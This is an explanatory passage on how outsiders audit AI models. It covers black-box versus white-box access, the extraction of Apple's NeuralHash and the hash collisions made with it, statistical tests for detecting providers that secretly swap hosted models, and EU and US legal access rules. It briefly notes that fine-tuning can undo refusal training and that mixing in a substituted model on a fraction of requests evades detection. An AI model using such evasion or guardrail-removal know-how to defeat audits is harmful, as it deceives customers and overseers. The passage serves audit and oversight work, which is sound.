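An auditor of a model on a server depends on the developer for any access beyond queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries are not enough. A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. The auditor may find some failures this way but can't rule out others on untested inputs.

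A language model might adapt its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can compare its answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but even if those answers match, questions the auditor didn't ask might reveal a bias. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal values differ between the two groups. If no classifier could use those values to distinguish the groups, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. This would be much stronger evidence against bias than matching answers, although methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect.

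White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model to see whether harmful abilities return. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of examples can undo this. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. This information can help auditors choose tests and find the cause of a fault.

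*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the advantages of black-box access. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work with any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. The paper describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit needs more than that.

An auditor of a model inside a product needs to examine the weights and test the app if the risk justifies the cost. An auditor who tests only the app can miss a backdoor, and examining the weights alone won't necessarily reveal faults elsewhere in the app, such as an error in image scaling.

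Developers worry that auditors could leak their weights or trade secrets, and that others might misuse a leaked model. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these risks. The developer could run the auditor's tests on its own servers and return only the results, or let the auditor prepare the tests on a mock model first. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers precedents for confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest.

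These arrangements need careful design because detailed results, such as unlimited gradients, can reveal a model's weights, just as the toy network's slopes revealed its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend a process for settling disputes over what an auditor may request.

The secrecy argument is weaker for an unencrypted model in a phone app, because every user already has the weights. Refusing to give an auditor the weights would protect little, although the developer could still have reasons to withhold the training data.

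### Apple's NeuralHash

The fourth question is what the surrounding software does with a model's output. A 2021 dispute over an Apple model shows how important this is.

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. A model on the phone, called NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a 96-bit code, which the system would compare with the codes of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, the code was meant to stay the same when someone resized or compressed the photo.

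Within two weeks, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reported finding NeuralHash in a version of iOS that Apple had released months earlier. He published a way to convert it to ONNX. The network takes a 360 × 360 picture and produces 128 numbers. A separate matrix turns these into 96 numbers, and each one becomes a 1 or a 0 depending on its sign. Anyone copying the model needed both the network and the matrix. Ygvar warned that his version's hashes could differ from an iPhone's by a few bits because of small differences in arithmetic.

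Once people could run the model, they could calculate its gradients. Within hours, the researcher Cory Cornelius published a meaningless grey picture with the same code as a photo of a dog. Others released programs that could produce such matches, called collisions, for a chosen code. Brad Dwyer, of the computer-vision company Roboflow, found two accidental collisions among about 1.4 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection.

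Apple replied that the extracted model was a generic version, not the final one it planned to use for iCloud. It added that it would review an account only after about 30 matches. Its servers would then check the pictures with a second, secret hashing method, and a person would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

Extracting the model showed that iPhones already contained a version of NeuralHash and that people could easily make different pictures produce the same hash. It didn't show how often the whole system would falsely report someone, because the second hashing method and the human review were outside the phone and the list of target codes was encrypted.

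The threshold protects against accidents better than against attackers. Apple reported three false matches in a test of 100 million photos. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos would have 0.0003 false matches on average, so reaching the threshold of 30 by chance would be extremely unlikely. An attacker could send someone 30 pictures made to match, but would first need the codes of real abuse images. The pictures would then have to get past the second hashing method and the reviewer, neither of which outsiders could test.

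They also couldn't verify Apple's statement that the final model would be different. An attested hash of the final model could have shown which model a phone was running, but not whether Apple's reviewers would catch a mistake. No test of the model could answer the wider criticism that governments might pressure Apple to search for other kinds of images. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

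### Checking a hosted model

Customers of a hosted language model can't inspect its weights. A provider could save money by using a smaller or more heavily quantised model under the same name. Because a language model's answers vary, a customer has to compare many of them to detect a substitution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups. The measure is

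$$D = S_{\text{copy}} + S_{\text{service}} - 2S_{\text{between}}$$

Each S is the average similarity of two randomly chosen answers. Suppose the model is asked to choose heads or tails, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy chooses heads 50% of the time and the service 80%. Two answers from the copy match 50% of the time, two from the service match 68% of the time, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service 50% of the time. D is therefore 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. D would be zero if the copy and the service chose heads equally often.

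"Model Equality Testing" used a similarity measure suited to longer texts to test 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove that the providers cheated, since quantisation, a watermark or a software error could also explain the difference. But customers who thought they were getting the original model were getting something else.

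With an average of ten answers per question, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, so some of the other 20 services may also have differed. The results are two years old and don't describe what those services run today.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If the service in the example used the altered model for one request in ten, it would choose heads 53% of the time, and D would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that this tactic is hard to detect with tests based only on text, as are slight changes such as quantisation. Log-probabilities provide stronger evidence, but many services don't return them.

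Both methods need a trustworthy reference for comparison. Anyone can run their own copy of a model with public weights, but a customer using a closed model can usually compare only with earlier answers from the same service. This may show that the service has changed, but not whether the earlier version was the one advertised. Cai and colleagues discuss attestation as an alternative, since secure hardware could identify the model without revealing its weights.

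### Legal access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives some officials access that ordinary auditors lack. As adopted in 2024, it has three main provisions on access to models.

| Provision | Who can obtain access | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | National market authorities | Documentation and training data of high-risk systems; source code as a last resort |
| Annex VII | Bodies that certify certain products | Documentation and data; the trained model and its parameters as a last resort |
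| Article 92 | The European Commission | General-purpose models, through an interface or other technical means, including source code |

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include many that help make decisions about jobs or credit, and safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. Under Article 74, an authority can demand a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights. Annex VII covers them as the model's "relevant parameters", but only for certification.

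Article 92 applies to models that can perform many tasks, such as large language models. The Commission can evaluate one to determine whether it complies when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin using this power on 2 August 2026.

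The powers over high-risk systems will matter less for now. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The later date would presumably apply to a skin-cancer app that counts as a medical device.

The Act doesn't require a bill of materials for AI, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, although the technical documentation for high-risk systems covers much of the same information. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Neither law gives outside researchers a general right to see a model's weights.

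### Reverse engineering for research

Researchers without official powers must rely on laws about reverse engineering, which mostly date from before apps contained neural networks. The EU's Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it normally, and a contract can't remove this right. Decompilation has stricter limits. The directive allows it without the owner's permission when the purpose is to make another program work with the original, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors. Neither rule clearly covers decompilation for a general audit.

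It is also unclear how the directive applies to weights, which are numbers rather than instructions. EU trade-secret law is more favourable because it generally permits someone to take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid contract forbids it.

In the United States, federal trade-secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain a secret. The more serious obstacle for an encrypted model is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. An exemption permits good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, but it may not cover someone who decrypts a hiring model to test it for racial bias.

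In 2024 researchers asked for a separate exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles they described came from providers' terms of service and account bans rather than the law on digital locks. This reasoning fits hosted models better than encrypted models on a phone, where the digital lock is the obstacle. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

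Contracts can limit research even where copyright and trade-secret law allow it. Many companies' terms prohibit reverse engineering, and US courts have enforced such terms. But a hospital can make its purchase of the skin-lesion app conditional on access to the model and the build record, and on the right to test them.
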